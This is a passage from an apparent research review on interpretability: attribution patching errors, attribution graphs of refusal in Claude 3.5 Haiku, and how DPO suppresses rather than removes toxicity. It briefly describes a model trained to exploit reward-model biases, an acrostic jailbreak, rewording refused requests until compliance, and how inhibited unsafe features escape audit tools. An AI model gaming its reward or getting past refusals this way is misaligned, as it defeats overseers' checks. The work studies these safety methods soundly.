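Effects of opposite sign can cancel when averaged over prompts, and errors in the estimates can make the cancellation worse. Suppose a component's exact effects on two pairs of prompts are +0.5 and −0.3, and the estimates are +0.4 and −0.4. The exact average is 0.1, but the estimated average is zero. Kramár and colleagues and Syed and colleagues both avoid this cancellation by averaging the absolute values of the estimates, which gives 0.4 here.

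Kramár and colleagues calculated a cancellation ratio for each component on the name task to see how often exact effects cancel in this way. The ratio has the same formula as the degree of suppression, with prompts in place of pathways. They report that cancellation was frequent, though they did not measure how many components a signed average would miss.

Taking absolute values discards the sign of each effect. A component that always raises the score by 0.4 gets the same result as one that always lowers it by 0.4, or one that does each half of the time. For a component that might produce refusals, researchers mainly want to know which of these it does. They can also report the signed average without extra computation, because both averages come from the same estimates. Absolute values also don't stop opposing routes from canceling on a single prompt, since the backward pass has already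 added those routes together.

### Correcting for curvature

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, studied the error in general. For one component, let δ be the change in its activation, g the gradient of the score, and H the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient itself changes. Then:

Exact effect = g · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

Attribution patching keeps only the first-order term of a Taylor expansion. Zhang and Wang found that most of its error comes from the second-order term, and that this curvature arises mainly in the network after the component. The full network's curvature was 2 to 66 times as large as that of a neuron's own activation function, and the correlation between the two was only 0.04.

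They use the second term in two ways. Adding it to the estimate gives a second-order correction, and dividing its size by the size of the first term gives a reliability score:

Reliability score = |½ δᵀHδ| / |g · δ|

A score near 0 suggests that the estimate is sound, and a score near 1 means that the error may be as large as the estimate. The extra term requires one more backward pass, which raised the time per prompt on Pythia-410M from 0.8 to 2.2 seconds. To keep the extra computation this small in large models, Zhang and Wang describe calculating the term for all components together. However, this shared calculation also includes interactions between components that would not arise from patching one component alone.

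When the change in activation is large, they split it into several steps and recalculate the gradient and curvature at each one. In the example of saturated attention, a single correction changes the estimate from −0.02 to only −0.10. Five steps give −0.92, close to the exact value of −0.88.

The table shows the average error for the five components with the largest exact effects, as a percentage of the range of exact effects.

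| Model and task | Attribution patching (1 backward pass) | One-step correction (2) | Five-step correction (10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, name task | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, name task | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual prompts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |
| Pythia-410M, name task | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |

On Pythia-410M, the one-step correction overshot and more than doubled the error. On factual prompts, which resemble the one about Barcelona, even five steps removed less than a tenth of the error. The correction works better for typical components than for the most important ones. Across all attention heads, one step reduced the median error by 72 to 90 percent, depending on the model.

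The correction improved the estimate for L4H11 in GPT-2 small, which Wang and colleagues classed as a previous token head but Zhang and Wang call a duplicate token head. The head's exact effect on the name task was 0.765, the seventh largest, but attribution patching gave 0.174 and ranked it 27th. The correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. The head's known role is early in the prompt, where it has no direct route to the final prediction, so cancellation between direct and indirect effects is unlikely to have caused the underestimate.

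Zhang and Wang also report smaller errors than with Kramár and colleagues' combined method, but that comparison is weak evidence about GradDrop because they had to write their own version. They describe GradDrop as suppressing gradients from components whose activation function moves into a different region, whereas the original drops whole layers.

### Reliability scores and opposing routes

Whether the reliability score would flag the component with effects of +1.00 and −0.90 depends on why its first-order estimate is wrong. Suppose that applying a fraction t of the patch has a direct effect of 1.00t and an indirect effect of −0.999t + 0.099t², which equal +1.00 and −0.90 at t = 1. The first-order estimate of the total effect is 0.001 and the second-order term is 0.099. The reliability score is therefore 99, which clearly flags the component, and adding the second-order term gives the correct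 total of exactly 0.10.

If both routes were linear, the first-order estimate would be 0.10 and the second-order term would be zero. The reliability score would correctly be 0, because the estimate of the net effect is exact. But the score would not show that two much larger, opposing effects produced that net effect. A component with a single, sharply curved route can also have a high score without any opposition. The score therefore detects errors in the estimate of the net effect, and it detects opposing routes only when they make those errors worse.

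The score is undefined when the first-order estimate is zero. In one of their proofs, Zhang and Wang set the score to infinity so that a researcher would always flag the component. Elsewhere they recommend looking at the absolute size of the error instead. The absolute error is more useful for finding hidden components, because a component that does nothing also has an estimate of zero, and the ratio of two tiny numbers can be large.

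The score is also a rough guide. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 40 percent of components, including 89 percent of those with errors above 50 percent, but only 36 percent of the flagged components had errors that large. Calculating the score requires the second-order term, so anyone who has it already has the one-step correction. The score is mainly useful for deciding where to use extra steps or exact patches.

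In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) instead patch a small sample of components exactly, find the median error, and shift all the unmeasured estimates by that amount. They use the remaining exact measurements on the components with the largest estimates. With 256 exact measurements per layer in Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the average error by 17 to 26 percent compared with using the same computing time to measure only the components with the largest estimates.

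They also learned each component's typical error from earlier prompts. This cut the error in average effects by 75 to 79 percent on factual prompts, but raised it by 52 percent on the name task in Qwen2.5-7B. Neither version is well suited to finding routes that nearly cancel. Correcting for the typical error will not restore a component whose error is unusually large, and both versions concentrate their exact measurements on components with large estimates. A hidden component could be included only by chance, as part of the small sample.

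### What exact patching would still miss

All these methods approximate exact patching, which itself measures a net effect. If the indirect effect in the example were −1.00 instead of −0.90, exact patching would give zero. GradDrop would still give the component a score of 1.00 / 35, or about 0.03, which might rank it high enough for an exact check, but the researcher would then see the zero and discard the component as a false positive. Testing more prompts would help if the cancellation were a coincidence, but not if a later component always offset the whole signal.

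Exact patching can also hide opposition within a component's output. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, compared copying a model's whole internal state from one input to another with copying only part of it. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, copying one learned direction of the final state moved the verdict on a film review about three times as far as copying the whole state. They proved that the effects of non-overlapping parts add up to the effect of the whole as long as the response is roughly linear, so the rest of the state must have moved the verdict in the opposite direction.

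However, this does not show that the model contains two opposing mechanisms. The training procedure rewarded a larger effect, so it selected a direction that the rest of the state opposed. When Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the training objective, to target the effect of the whole state, most of the excess disappeared.

A researcher can avoid this bias by choosing the routes before measuring any effects. One way is to patch the component exactly while holding one later layer at its clean output, then repeat this for each later layer. In the example with effects of +1.00 and −1.00, holding the layer that carries the −1.00 effect would change the result from 0 to 1.00. Testing every later layer takes up to 35 extra runs per component in a 36-layer model, so the method is practical only for a short list of components. GradDrop could supply that list, provided the researcher keeps the components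 for which ordinary patching gives zero.

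## A default refusal switched off by recognition in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The opposing heads and neurons described so far stay active, so researchers can measure their contributions. Inhibition can also switch a component off completely, and then many attribution methods give it no score. In March 2025 the AI company Anthropic published an example from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. When a user asks this model about a person, features that promote declining to answer are on by default, and features that respond to a familiar name inhibit them.

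### Attribution graphs

The evidence comes from attribution graphs, which trace how a model arrived at one token of its response to one prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) explains the method. Single neurons are poor units for such a graph because each tends to respond to many unrelated things. The researchers therefore trained a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the outputs of the model's MLP blocks from learned features. Many of these features have recognizable meanings, such as "basketball". The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active at a typical token.

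The nodes of the graph are the active features, the tokens of the prompt, the likely output tokens, and error nodes for whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce. The edges have signs:

Edge from s to t = activation of s × weight from s to t

The researchers hold the attention patterns and normalization factors at their original values, which makes these effects linear. The edges into a feature then add up to its total input, and the feature becomes active only if that total exceeds a threshold. A negative edge means one feature inhibits another.

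Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so a pruning step keeps only the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output. This step uses the absolute size of each edge, so inhibition counts as much as excitation. Researchers then group similar features by hand and test the resulting explanation by changing those features in the original model.

### A famous name and an unknown one

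In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used attribution graphs to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku responds to unfamiliar names. They report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so this case was selected from the successes.

When Claude 3.5 Haiku was given the plain text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", with no dialogue around it, it continued with "Pickleball". When a user asked the same thing as a question, the model apologized and said it could not find a record of a sports figure with that name.

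The graph for the start of the apology contained two competing routes. In one, sports features promoted the names of sports. The other, stronger route ran through "can't answer" features, which respond when the assistant lacks information or disputes the premise of a question. Features that respond to any user-assistant dialogue activated the "can't answer" features directly, which suggests that declining is the default for every question. "Unknown name" features added to the effect. Their input came from the tokens of the name and from a general feature for first names, so they also seem to be on by default whenever a name appears.

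When asked about Michael Jordan, the model answered "Basketball". Features related to Jordan activated "known answer" and "known entity" features, which inhibited the "can't answer" features. The "can't answer" features were all inactive or weaker than they were for Batkin.

A familiar name therefore both promotes and suppresses refusal. Like any name, it excites the "unknown name" features, but it also inhibits them through recognition. This is inconsistent mediation, with the name as the cause. The dialogue format also promotes refusal, but it is a separate cause, so its conflict with recognition is ordinary opposition.

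Lindsey and colleagues tested the account by changing each group of features. Activating the "known answer" and "known entity" features on the Batkin question made the model name a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. Inhibiting the "known answer" features on the Jordan question sometimes produced words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified". Most interventions on the "can't answer" and "unknown name" features also gave the expected results, but activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline the Jordan question.

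The interventions also had to be very strong compared with the features' activations on the original prompts. They therefore show what the features can do more clearly than what they normally do, and Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they had found only part of the mechanism. The changes in the model's answers are the best evidence, because Ameisen and colleagues point out that the direct effect of one feature on another is almost certain to match the graph, which uses the same fixed weights as the experiment.

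### A recognized name with a missing fact

The same mechanism may explain some hallucinations, in which a model makes up information. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. It declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher and one of Lindsey's co-authors.

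None of the "known answer" features from the Jordan question were active for Batson, and activating them made the model hallucinate. Several were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan. Inhibiting them substantially increased the activity of the "can't answer" features and eventually produced a refusal. Lindsey and colleagues infer that the model recognized Karpathy's name without knowing the fact, and that this recognition suppressed the refusal. The model then began to answer and made a plausible guess based on his field.

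Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found features for known and unknown entities in other models using sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's activations into learned features. They learned the features from a base model, before any chat training, yet the same features affected refusals in the chat model, so chat training may have reused an existing mechanism. They also found that these features disrupt the attention heads that normally carry facts about an entity to the end of the prompt. An attribution graph would miss that effect because it holds attention fixed.

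Ferrando and colleagues counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. A feature chosen this way can indicate that the model knows something about a person, but not that it knows the fact in question. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, a 2026 study of four Bielik models, likewise separates familiarity with a name from factual reliability. The models' internal activity distinguished well-known from fabricated athletes, cities, writers and musicians.

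Training a model to decline may not fix errors like the one about Karpathy. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) distinguishes hallucinations that draw on real knowledge of the subject from those that don't. The researchers trained models on 1,000 questions that had led to the first kind, each paired with a refusal, along with 1,000 correct answers. The models then refused only 33 percent of new questions that had led to the same kind of error. The internal states behind these errors varied too much from subject to subject for the models to learn a common pattern.

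Adding the "unknown entity" feature to Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, made it decline nearly all questions about unknown entities, and adding the "known entity" feature made it invent facts about a player who did not exist. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026) treats these results as evidence about steering and asks separately whether the model relies on the features when nobody adds them. The same question applies to the strong interventions on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

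### Models that answer by default

Not all models decline by default. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, gave three small open models 784 factual questions. Qwen3-1.7B refused 147 of them, all about events after its training data ended. It refused none of the obscure questions about earlier events, though it got about two thirds of them wrong. Of the questions about later events that each model failed to answer correctly, Qwen refused 37 percent and Llama 3.2 3B refused 97.5 percent.

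Kazei also searched 32,768 learned features in Qwen. One of them promoted the opening words of a refusal, but none marked made-up answers in a comparable way. Hallucination in this model seems to be an ordinary attempt to answer without the needed fact, and there seems to be no default refusal for recognition to switch off. When Kazei pushed the model's internal state strongly away from refusal on 30 questions it had refused, 77 percent of the responses became wrong answers, so the refusals had mostly not been blocking correct ones.

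Kazei groups Llama with Claude 3.5 Haiku and suggests that the default depends on training after the initial phase. The refusal rate is weak evidence for that grouping. Nearly every question about later events mentions a year, so Llama may be responding to the date. A model can also refuse often without having features that recognize familiar names and inhibit refusal.

### How an inhibited feature disappears

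Inhibition of the "can't answer" features explains much of why the model answers the Jordan question, but the standard graph leaves out any feature that recognition has fully inhibited. The invented numbers below show why. They give the inputs to one "can't answer" feature for three names, with a threshold of 0, and the inputs to a feature unrelated to any of the prompts.

| | Unknown name | Slightly familiar name | Famous name | Unrelated feature |
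|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input from dialogue features | +5 | +5 | +5 | 0 |
| Input from "unknown name" features | +2 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Input from "known answer" features | 0 | −4 | −8 | 0 |
| Total input | 7 | 2 | −3 | 0 |
| Activation | 7 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Included in the graph | Yes | Yes | No | No |

For the slightly familiar name, the graph includes the feature and the inhibitory edge of −4. For the famous name, inhibition is twice as strong, but the feature's activation is 0, so the graph includes neither the feature nor the edge of −8. It also omits the unrelated feature, which nothing inhibited. Pruning may then remove the "known answer" features too, since they have lost a route to the output.

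Inhibition is easier to see when its target stays in the graph, as a likely output token does. Lindsey and colleagues often found late features that lower the score of the token the model is about to produce, such as "Austin" when the prompt asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They suspect these features regulate confidence, as the copy suppression head in GPT-2 small may do. *ADAG* (2026), which automates the description of such graphs, found a group of neurons that suppressed southern capitals on the same prompt. Ablating the group raised the probability of "Austin" from 96.5 to 98.4 percent.

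Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes only active features matter, and they give the "can't answer" features as a counterexample. The same limitation applies to *circuit-tracer*, an open-source implementation, which computes the effects only of features with nonzero activations.

Studying the weights across many prompts doesn't solve the problem. Millions of features have some weight between them, and many of these weights never matter because the two features are never active together. To filter them out, Ameisen and colleagues rescale the weight from feature i to feature j using the features' activations aᵢ and aⱼ:

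Rescaled weight = weight × average of (aᵢ × aⱼ) / average of aⱼ

If feature i always prevents feature j from activating, then aᵢ × aⱼ is always zero. The filter therefore discards the most effective inhibitory connections along with the irrelevant ones.

### Recovering the missing feature

Lindsey and colleagues found the inhibition by comparing two prompts. The "can't answer" features were active on the Batkin question, so the researchers knew to trace the inputs to those features on the Jordan question. A feature's total input is still a sum of edges when the feature is inactive. In the example, that sum is 5 − 8 = −3, which shows both the excitation and the inhibition. *DifFRACT* (2026) applies this idea to image-generating models by explaining a feature's input instead of its activation, so the graph remains informative when the feature is off.

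The researcher still has to choose which suspected feature to add by hand, and Ameisen and colleagues note that this gives up one of the main attractions of attribution graphs, the ability to explore them without a hypothesis. They suggest ablating active features one at a time and looking for inactive features that switch on. This would work in the example, because removing the −8 leaves an input of +5. But if two features each contributed −6 instead, the total would be −7 and removing either would leave −1, so the inhibited feature would stay off until the researcher removed both.

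### Unsafe tendencies in a harmless answer

Suppose a feature that promotes a dangerous answer receives +6 from a request and −7 from a feature that detects the danger. The first feature stays off and does not appear in the graph of the model's harmless answer. A model that had never learned the first feature could have the same graph. As in the opening example, the difference between the models would appear only if further training or an unusual prompt weakened the inhibition. Unlike the gradient errors in Pythia-12B, this omission can occur even when every edge in the graph is exact.

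Attribution graphs can reveal an unsafe tendency when its features are active. Lindsey and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had trained to exploit known biases in the models that score answers during training. One feature representing these biases was active in all 100 short dialogues, but in only one of the same 100 texts without the dialogue format. Features of this kind appeared in the graphs of the model exploiting the biases, and inhibiting them made it do so less often. The researchers knew about the hidden goal beforehand, and nothing was suppressing these features.

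Without such advance knowledge, it is hard to find a suitable contrasting prompt. A famous name and an obscure one are easy to choose, but finding a prompt that brings out an unknown unsafe tendency would already expose the problem. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method could easily miss computation that matters for safety, and that finding nothing unsafe would be only very modest evidence that a model is safe.

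A feature may also be inactive because nothing excited it. In one test, a prompt disguised a dangerous word by spelling it with the initials of other words, and Claude 3.5 Haiku began to comply before it refused. The graph could not show why the refusal features were mostly inactive at first. A comparison with a direct request suggested the model had not yet connected the decoded word with the request for instructions. When the researchers activated a feature that combined the two, features for harmful requests switched on and the model could refuse immediately. The refusal features had apparently lacked input, so inhibition is not needed to explain why they were inactive.

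In *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations*, Swain and Dutta (2026) try to distinguish the two cases automatically. They score a feature by multiplying how strongly the prompt drives it, how strongly active features inhibit it, and how often ablating it turns a refusal into compliance. In three instruction-tuned models, rewording a refused request until the model complied generally increased the inhibition of the highest-scoring features and lowered their activation. Weakening the inhibition or restoring a single feature rarely brought the refusal back, which suggests refusal depends on several features together.

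The score may still overlook the most strongly inhibited features. Swain and Dutta measure a feature's drive from the residual stream after the inhibiting features have written to it. For the famous name in the table, they would measure −3 instead of the +5 the feature received before inhibition, so the feature would seem to lack drive. They also consider only features that are active on at least some refused requests, so they would miss a feature that other features keep inactive on every prompt in the dataset.

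## Toxicity before and after preference training

Safety training can reduce a harmful behavior without removing the parts of the model that produce it. Researchers have studied this closely for toxic language and direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method of training a model toward answers that people prefer. Each training example has a prompt, a preferred answer y₊ and a rejected answer y₋. DPO compares the model with a frozen copy from before the training, the reference model, and minimizes:

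Loss = −log σ(β × [log(p(y₊) / p_ref(y₊)) − log(p(y₋) / p_ref(y₋))])

Here p and p_ref are the probabilities that the model and the reference give an answer, σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model may move from the reference. The loss starts at 0.69. With β = 0.1, doubling the probability of the preferred answer and halving that of the rejected one lowers the loss to 0.63. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, notes that DPO needs no separate model to score answers and generates no new answers during training.

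### A few toxic neurons

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) applied DPO to GPT-2 medium using 24,576 pairs of toxic and nontoxic continuations. On prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

To find out why, they trained a linear probe to recognize toxic comments from the model's final residual stream, then looked for MLP neurons whose output patterns pointed in nearly the same direction as the probe. Many of these toxic neurons promoted swear words and insults. Subtracting just one of their output patterns from the final residual stream lowered the original model's toxicity to 0.305.

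DPO barely changed any weights, including those of the toxic neurons. Small changes across earlier layers added up to a shift in the residual stream, which activated these neurons less. Lee and colleagues concluded that DPO had bypassed the model's toxic capabilities without removing them.

The weight changes are easy to misread because most of the changed output patterns moved in the opposite direction to the shift in the stream. GPT-2's inactive neurons have slightly negative activations, so if a neuron's activation is −0.1, moving its output pattern by +1 in some direction moves the stream by −0.1 in that direction.

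### Patching the trained activations into the original model

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, tested how much of the reduction in toxicity came from lower activations in toxic neurons. They applied DPO to four models and measured toxicity on 1,199 prompts. In each original model, they then set selected neurons to their average activations from the trained version. If the toxic neurons explained the reduction, patching them should have lowered toxicity about as much as training did.

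In Llama-3.1-8B, DPO lowered toxicity from 0.496 to 0.241. Patching the seven neurons that most clearly promoted toxic words lowered it only from 0.496 to 0.491, achieving 2 percent of DPO's reduction. Patching the 256 neurons most aligned with the probe lowered it to 0.488, achieving 3 percent. Across the four models, the larger set accounted for 2.5 to 24 percent of the reduction. The highest figure was for GPT-2 medium, the model Lee and colleagues had studied.

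Yang and colleagues then measured each MLP neuron's contribution along the probe's direction before and after training. A neuron's contribution is its activation multiplied by its pattern's alignment with the probe. Between 52 and 58 percent of neurons moved away from toxicity, and the rest moved toward it. The net change in a layer was therefore the difference between two larger sums, the total movement away from toxicity and the total movement toward it.

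The researchers divided the neurons that moved away from toxicity into four groups, based on whether a neuron's pattern points toward or away from toxicity and whether its activation before training was positive or negative. The activations and contributions in the table are invented and use alignments of +0.5 and −0.5. The last two columns give the results for Llama, where they added the groups to the patch one at a time.

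| Pattern | Activation before training | Example activation | Example contribution | Share of neurons that moved away | Toxicity after adding the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | Positive | 2.0 → 1.9 | +1.00 → +0.95 | 25.4% | 0.488 |
| Anti-toxic | Negative | −0.12 → −0.10 | +0.06 → +0.05 | 25.5% | 0.465 |
| Toxic | Negative | −0.10 → −0.12 | −0.05 → −0.06 | 24.4% | 0.391 |
| Anti-toxic | Positive | 2.0 → 2.1 | −1.00 → −1.05 | 24.6% | 0.278 |

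Patching all four groups reproduced 85 percent of the improvement in Llama, which is good evidence that a few toxic neurons are not the whole explanation. The contribution of each group is less clear, because the last two groups added account for 86 percent of the total reduction from patching, even though all four lowered the projection by similar amounts. The effect of each group may depend on which groups the researchers had already patched, as it did for pairs of heads in the name task.

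The table below compares the four models. "Opposing neurons" are those that moved toward toxicity during training.

| Model | Before DPO | After DPO | 256 toxic neurons patched | Four groups patched | Opposing neurons patched | Neurons moving away from toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.139 | 0.853 | 58% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.278 | 0.536 | 53% |
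| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.260 | 0.686 | 52% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.138 | 0.611 | 52% |

In GPT-2 and Mistral, patching the four groups lowered toxicity more than DPO did. Yang and colleagues suggest that this is because the patch leaves out the opposing neurons. By the same reasoning, patching should have brought toxicity below the DPO scores of 0.241 in Llama and 0.245 in Gemma, but the patched scores were 0.278 and 0.260. In Llama, the four groups lowered toxicity by 0.218 and the opposing neurons raised it by 0.040. If these effects were additive, the net reduction would be 0.178, but DPO reduced toxicity by 0.255. The difference could come from interactions between neurons, changes in the attention heads, or the use of average activations.

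The patch that raised GPT-2's toxicity score to 0.853 also multiplied the model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts ordinary text, by almost 20. Some of the rise in toxicity may therefore reflect general damage to the model.

### What undirected drift would look like

The near-even split suggests a contest between toxic and anti-toxic neurons, but training could also produce it by nudging neurons at random. Suppose each neuron's contribution changes by an independent random amount, with increases and decreases equally likely. About half of the neurons will then move away from toxicity and half toward it. For normally distributed changes, the typical degree of suppression is:

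Degree of suppression ≈ 1 − 1/√N

N is the number of neurons. Llama has 458,752 MLP neurons, so the formula gives 0.999. Even with no part of the model opposing another, the two opposing sums would be hundreds of times larger than the net change.

The patching results do not rule this out, because Yang and colleagues chose the neurons by the direction in which they had moved. Patching only the changes that point away from toxicity would probably reduce it even if every change were random. The four groups don't provide independent evidence either, because every neuron that moves away from toxicity falls into one of them unless its alignment or activation is exactly zero. About half of Llama's neurons have positive activations, so if half of the patterns align with the probe, chance alone would put a quarter of the neurons in each group. In GPT-2 medium, 87 percent of all neurons have negative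 activations, and the two groups with negative activations contain 90 percent of the neurons that moved away.

Yang and colleagues found almost no correlation between how a neuron's activation changed and how closely its pattern aligned with the probe. The correlation was 0.001 in Llama and at most 0.004 in the other models. They describe these activation changes as largely random.

A second check gave a similar result. It replaced the probe in GPT-2 medium with three directions that captured different kinds of toxic language, such as swearing and sexual terms. About 74 percent of the neurons moved away from toxicity along at least one direction and toward it along another. This is close to the 75 percent expected by chance if movement along each direction were independent and equally likely to be toward or away from toxicity.

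Drift alone is still unlikely to explain the whole result. If 458,752 neurons were independent and equally likely to move either way, a 53 percent share would be about 40 standard deviations above an even split. Neurons that read the same residual stream are not independent, so the true odds are less extreme, but a weak overall tendency away from toxicity is plausible. Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, also found that DPO changed activations most in the neurons whose patterns pointed most strongly toward or away from toxicity. They measured the size of each change but not its direction, so this is compatible with the near-zero correlation. However, these neurons may respond more to toxic text, in which case almost any training could change them more than other neurons.

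A third explanation needs neither random drift nor organized opposition. *MetaSteer* (2026) approximates DPO as adding one roughly fixed direction to the model's hidden state:

h_DPO(x) ≈ h₀(x) + αd

This fits the fairly uniform shift that Lee and colleagues saw in the residual stream. Each later neuron would respond to the added direction d according to its own input weights, so some would move toward toxicity as a side effect, even if the shift as a whole reduced it.

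### Experiments that could separate the explanations

A neuron's projection on the probe does not measure its causal effect on toxicity. Probe weights can reflect noise correction, as in the classifier with two inputs, and the projection leaves out the neuron's effects through later layers. Patching tests for a causal effect, but it needs better controls.

As a control, researchers could train the same model with DPO on preferences unrelated to toxicity, such as formal over informal writing. They could then select the neurons that moved away from toxicity and patch them as before. If toxicity again fell by about 0.2, the selection procedure would explain most of the result. If it hardly fell, the result would depend on something specific to toxicity training.

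Another control would be to mean-ablate the same neurons in the original model, which would show how much toxicity falls just because their activations no longer vary with the input.

Researchers could test whether the opposing neurons form an organized pathway by repeating the training with different random seeds. An organized pathway should involve many of the same neurons each time, while drift should usually affect different ones. Researchers could also set only the opposing neurons in the trained model back to their activations from the original model. If those neurons' changes counteract the training, toxicity in Llama should then fall below 0.241. Showing that the neurons act as a counterweight like L10H7 would also require a dose experiment to test whether they respond in proportion to the toxic signal. To test the single-direction account, researchers could add d to the original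 model and check whether the same neurons move in the same directions as they do under DPO.

*Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) shows how such controls can work for a different behavior. It examines why models abandon a correct answer when a user suggests a wrong one. In two series of models, the suggestion had more influence after a final stage of reinforcement learning than after DPO. Swapping the attention patterns of six middle layers between the two versions moved each version 61 to 73 percent of the way toward the other's behavior.

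At first, some randomly chosen sets of layers had effects just as large. Gupta and colleagues then noticed that these sets included a layer with an important head from the same circuit. For each series, they drew 20 new random sets that excluded the relevant layers, and none moved the behavior by more than 30 percent. Swapping activations in both directions and comparing the results with those from random sets of the same size would also make the toxicity results more convincing.

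Their results also suggest that the heads involved in this behavior existed before preference training. Copying the original model's query and output weights for these heads into the trained model hardly changed how often it gave in. Post-training seems mainly to have changed when and how strongly the model used them.

### Removed, outweighed or not triggered

A "suppressed" toxic tendency can be in one of three states. It may be removed, so that no component can produce it. It may be outweighed, meaning the toxic components are still active, but other components counteract them more strongly. Or it may be untriggered, meaning the toxic components remain, but the input no longer activates them. In the original two-path example, the refusal component largely outweighs the unsafe route. If an earlier component kept the unsafe route from activating, the unsafe route and the refusal component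 could both contribute zero, and the tendency would be untriggered.

| Test | Removed | Outweighed | Not triggered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record the toxic components on a toxic prompt | Gone, or no longer toxic in effect | Active | Weak or inactive |
| Disable the components that push against toxicity at the output | Little change | Toxicity rises | Little change |
| Activate the original toxic components | Little change | Small rise, since they are already active | Toxicity rises |
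| Train on unrelated data | No return expected | May return if the balance shifts | May return if something triggers the components again |
| Train on toxic data | Returns no faster than in a model that never had the tendency | Can return quickly | Can return quickly |

The toxicity studies give little evidence that DPO removes the toxic tendency, because the toxic neurons keep almost the same weights. These neurons activate less after DPO, which fits a tendency that is still present but not triggered. Anti-toxic neurons activate more, which looks more like the tendency being outweighed, but only if the projections reflect real effects on the output. Both could be true of different neurons in the same model. *Perturbation Probing* (Liu, Li and Wu, 2026) likewise found that neurons selected for a behavior without regard to sign can include some that promote it and others that suppress it,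 so their effects partly cancel.

Safety training can be undone, as Lee and colleagues confirmed for their model. So the training probably didn't remove the toxic tendency completely, but this doesn't show whether the tendency was outweighed or simply not triggered. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for safety, reports that safety training is often described as a "wrapper" around existing capabilities, which is consistent with either explanation.

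Even in a very simple network, a feature's absence from the output is weak evidence that training removed it. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, trained small networks to stop outputting one of 16 features. They measured how well the output distinguished inputs with the feature from inputs without it, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. After training, the score was 0.505. Restoring one constant, which had kept the signal below the output's threshold, raised the score to 0.815.

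That recovery depended on which parts of the network the training could change. When Samanta and colleagues also let it change the layer that encoded the features, restoring the constant gave only 0.501. A linear probe of the internal state did almost as badly, although more flexible classifiers could still detect some of the feature. These are toy networks, but they show that a feature can survive training even when it no longer affects the output or a linear probe fails to detect it.

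The suppressed networks also show why interventions need negative controls. Another change to them increased the output, but they then responded more strongly to inputs without the feature than to inputs with it. A toxicity experiment that tests only toxic prompts can't detect this kind of failure, since an intervention might make the model toxic on all prompts without restoring its original tendency.

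Researchers also disagree about what counts as removal. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) treats knowledge as concealed if a prompt or other trigger can bring it back without changing the weights, and as erased if none can. According to the paper, light training may still restore some erased knowledge. Under this definition, a tendency could count as erased while the components behind it remained in the weights.

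### What further training can reveal

If a suppressed tendency returns after a little more training, some of it may have remained in the model. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied a 20-billion-parameter model that gave harmful answers to 29.5 percent of test prompts after training on insecure computer code. Ordinary supervised training on safe answers reduced the rate to 3.83 percent. Further training on the original data raised it to 14.82 percent.

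He and colleagues also developed a method that trains the model to recover when an answer starts badly. With this method, harmful answers stayed below 2 percent through the same further training. Two models can therefore look similar right after safety training but differ greatly in how long the effect lasts.

Unrelated training on reasoning problems hardly changed the rate of harmful answers. It had a larger effect on another behavior the same base model had learned, copying wrong answers hinted at in the prompt. Supervised training reduced this copying to 5.9 percent, but the unrelated training then raised it to 11.1 percent. The increase is more consistent with a tendency that was outweighed or not triggered than with one that had been removed.

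A tendency's quick return is harder to interpret when the further training uses the original kind of data, because a model can also learn something new quickly. *DETER* (2026) studied models whose developers had filtered medical text out of the initial training data. The largest filtered model needed only about 100,000 tokens of medical research text to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. But *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that filtering dangerous material from the training data of a 6.9-billion-parameter model remained effective in tests with up to 305 million tokens of further training. How fast a model learns something for the first time varies greatly with the model, the subject and the measure, so a study of suppression needs its own comparison with a model that never had the tendency.

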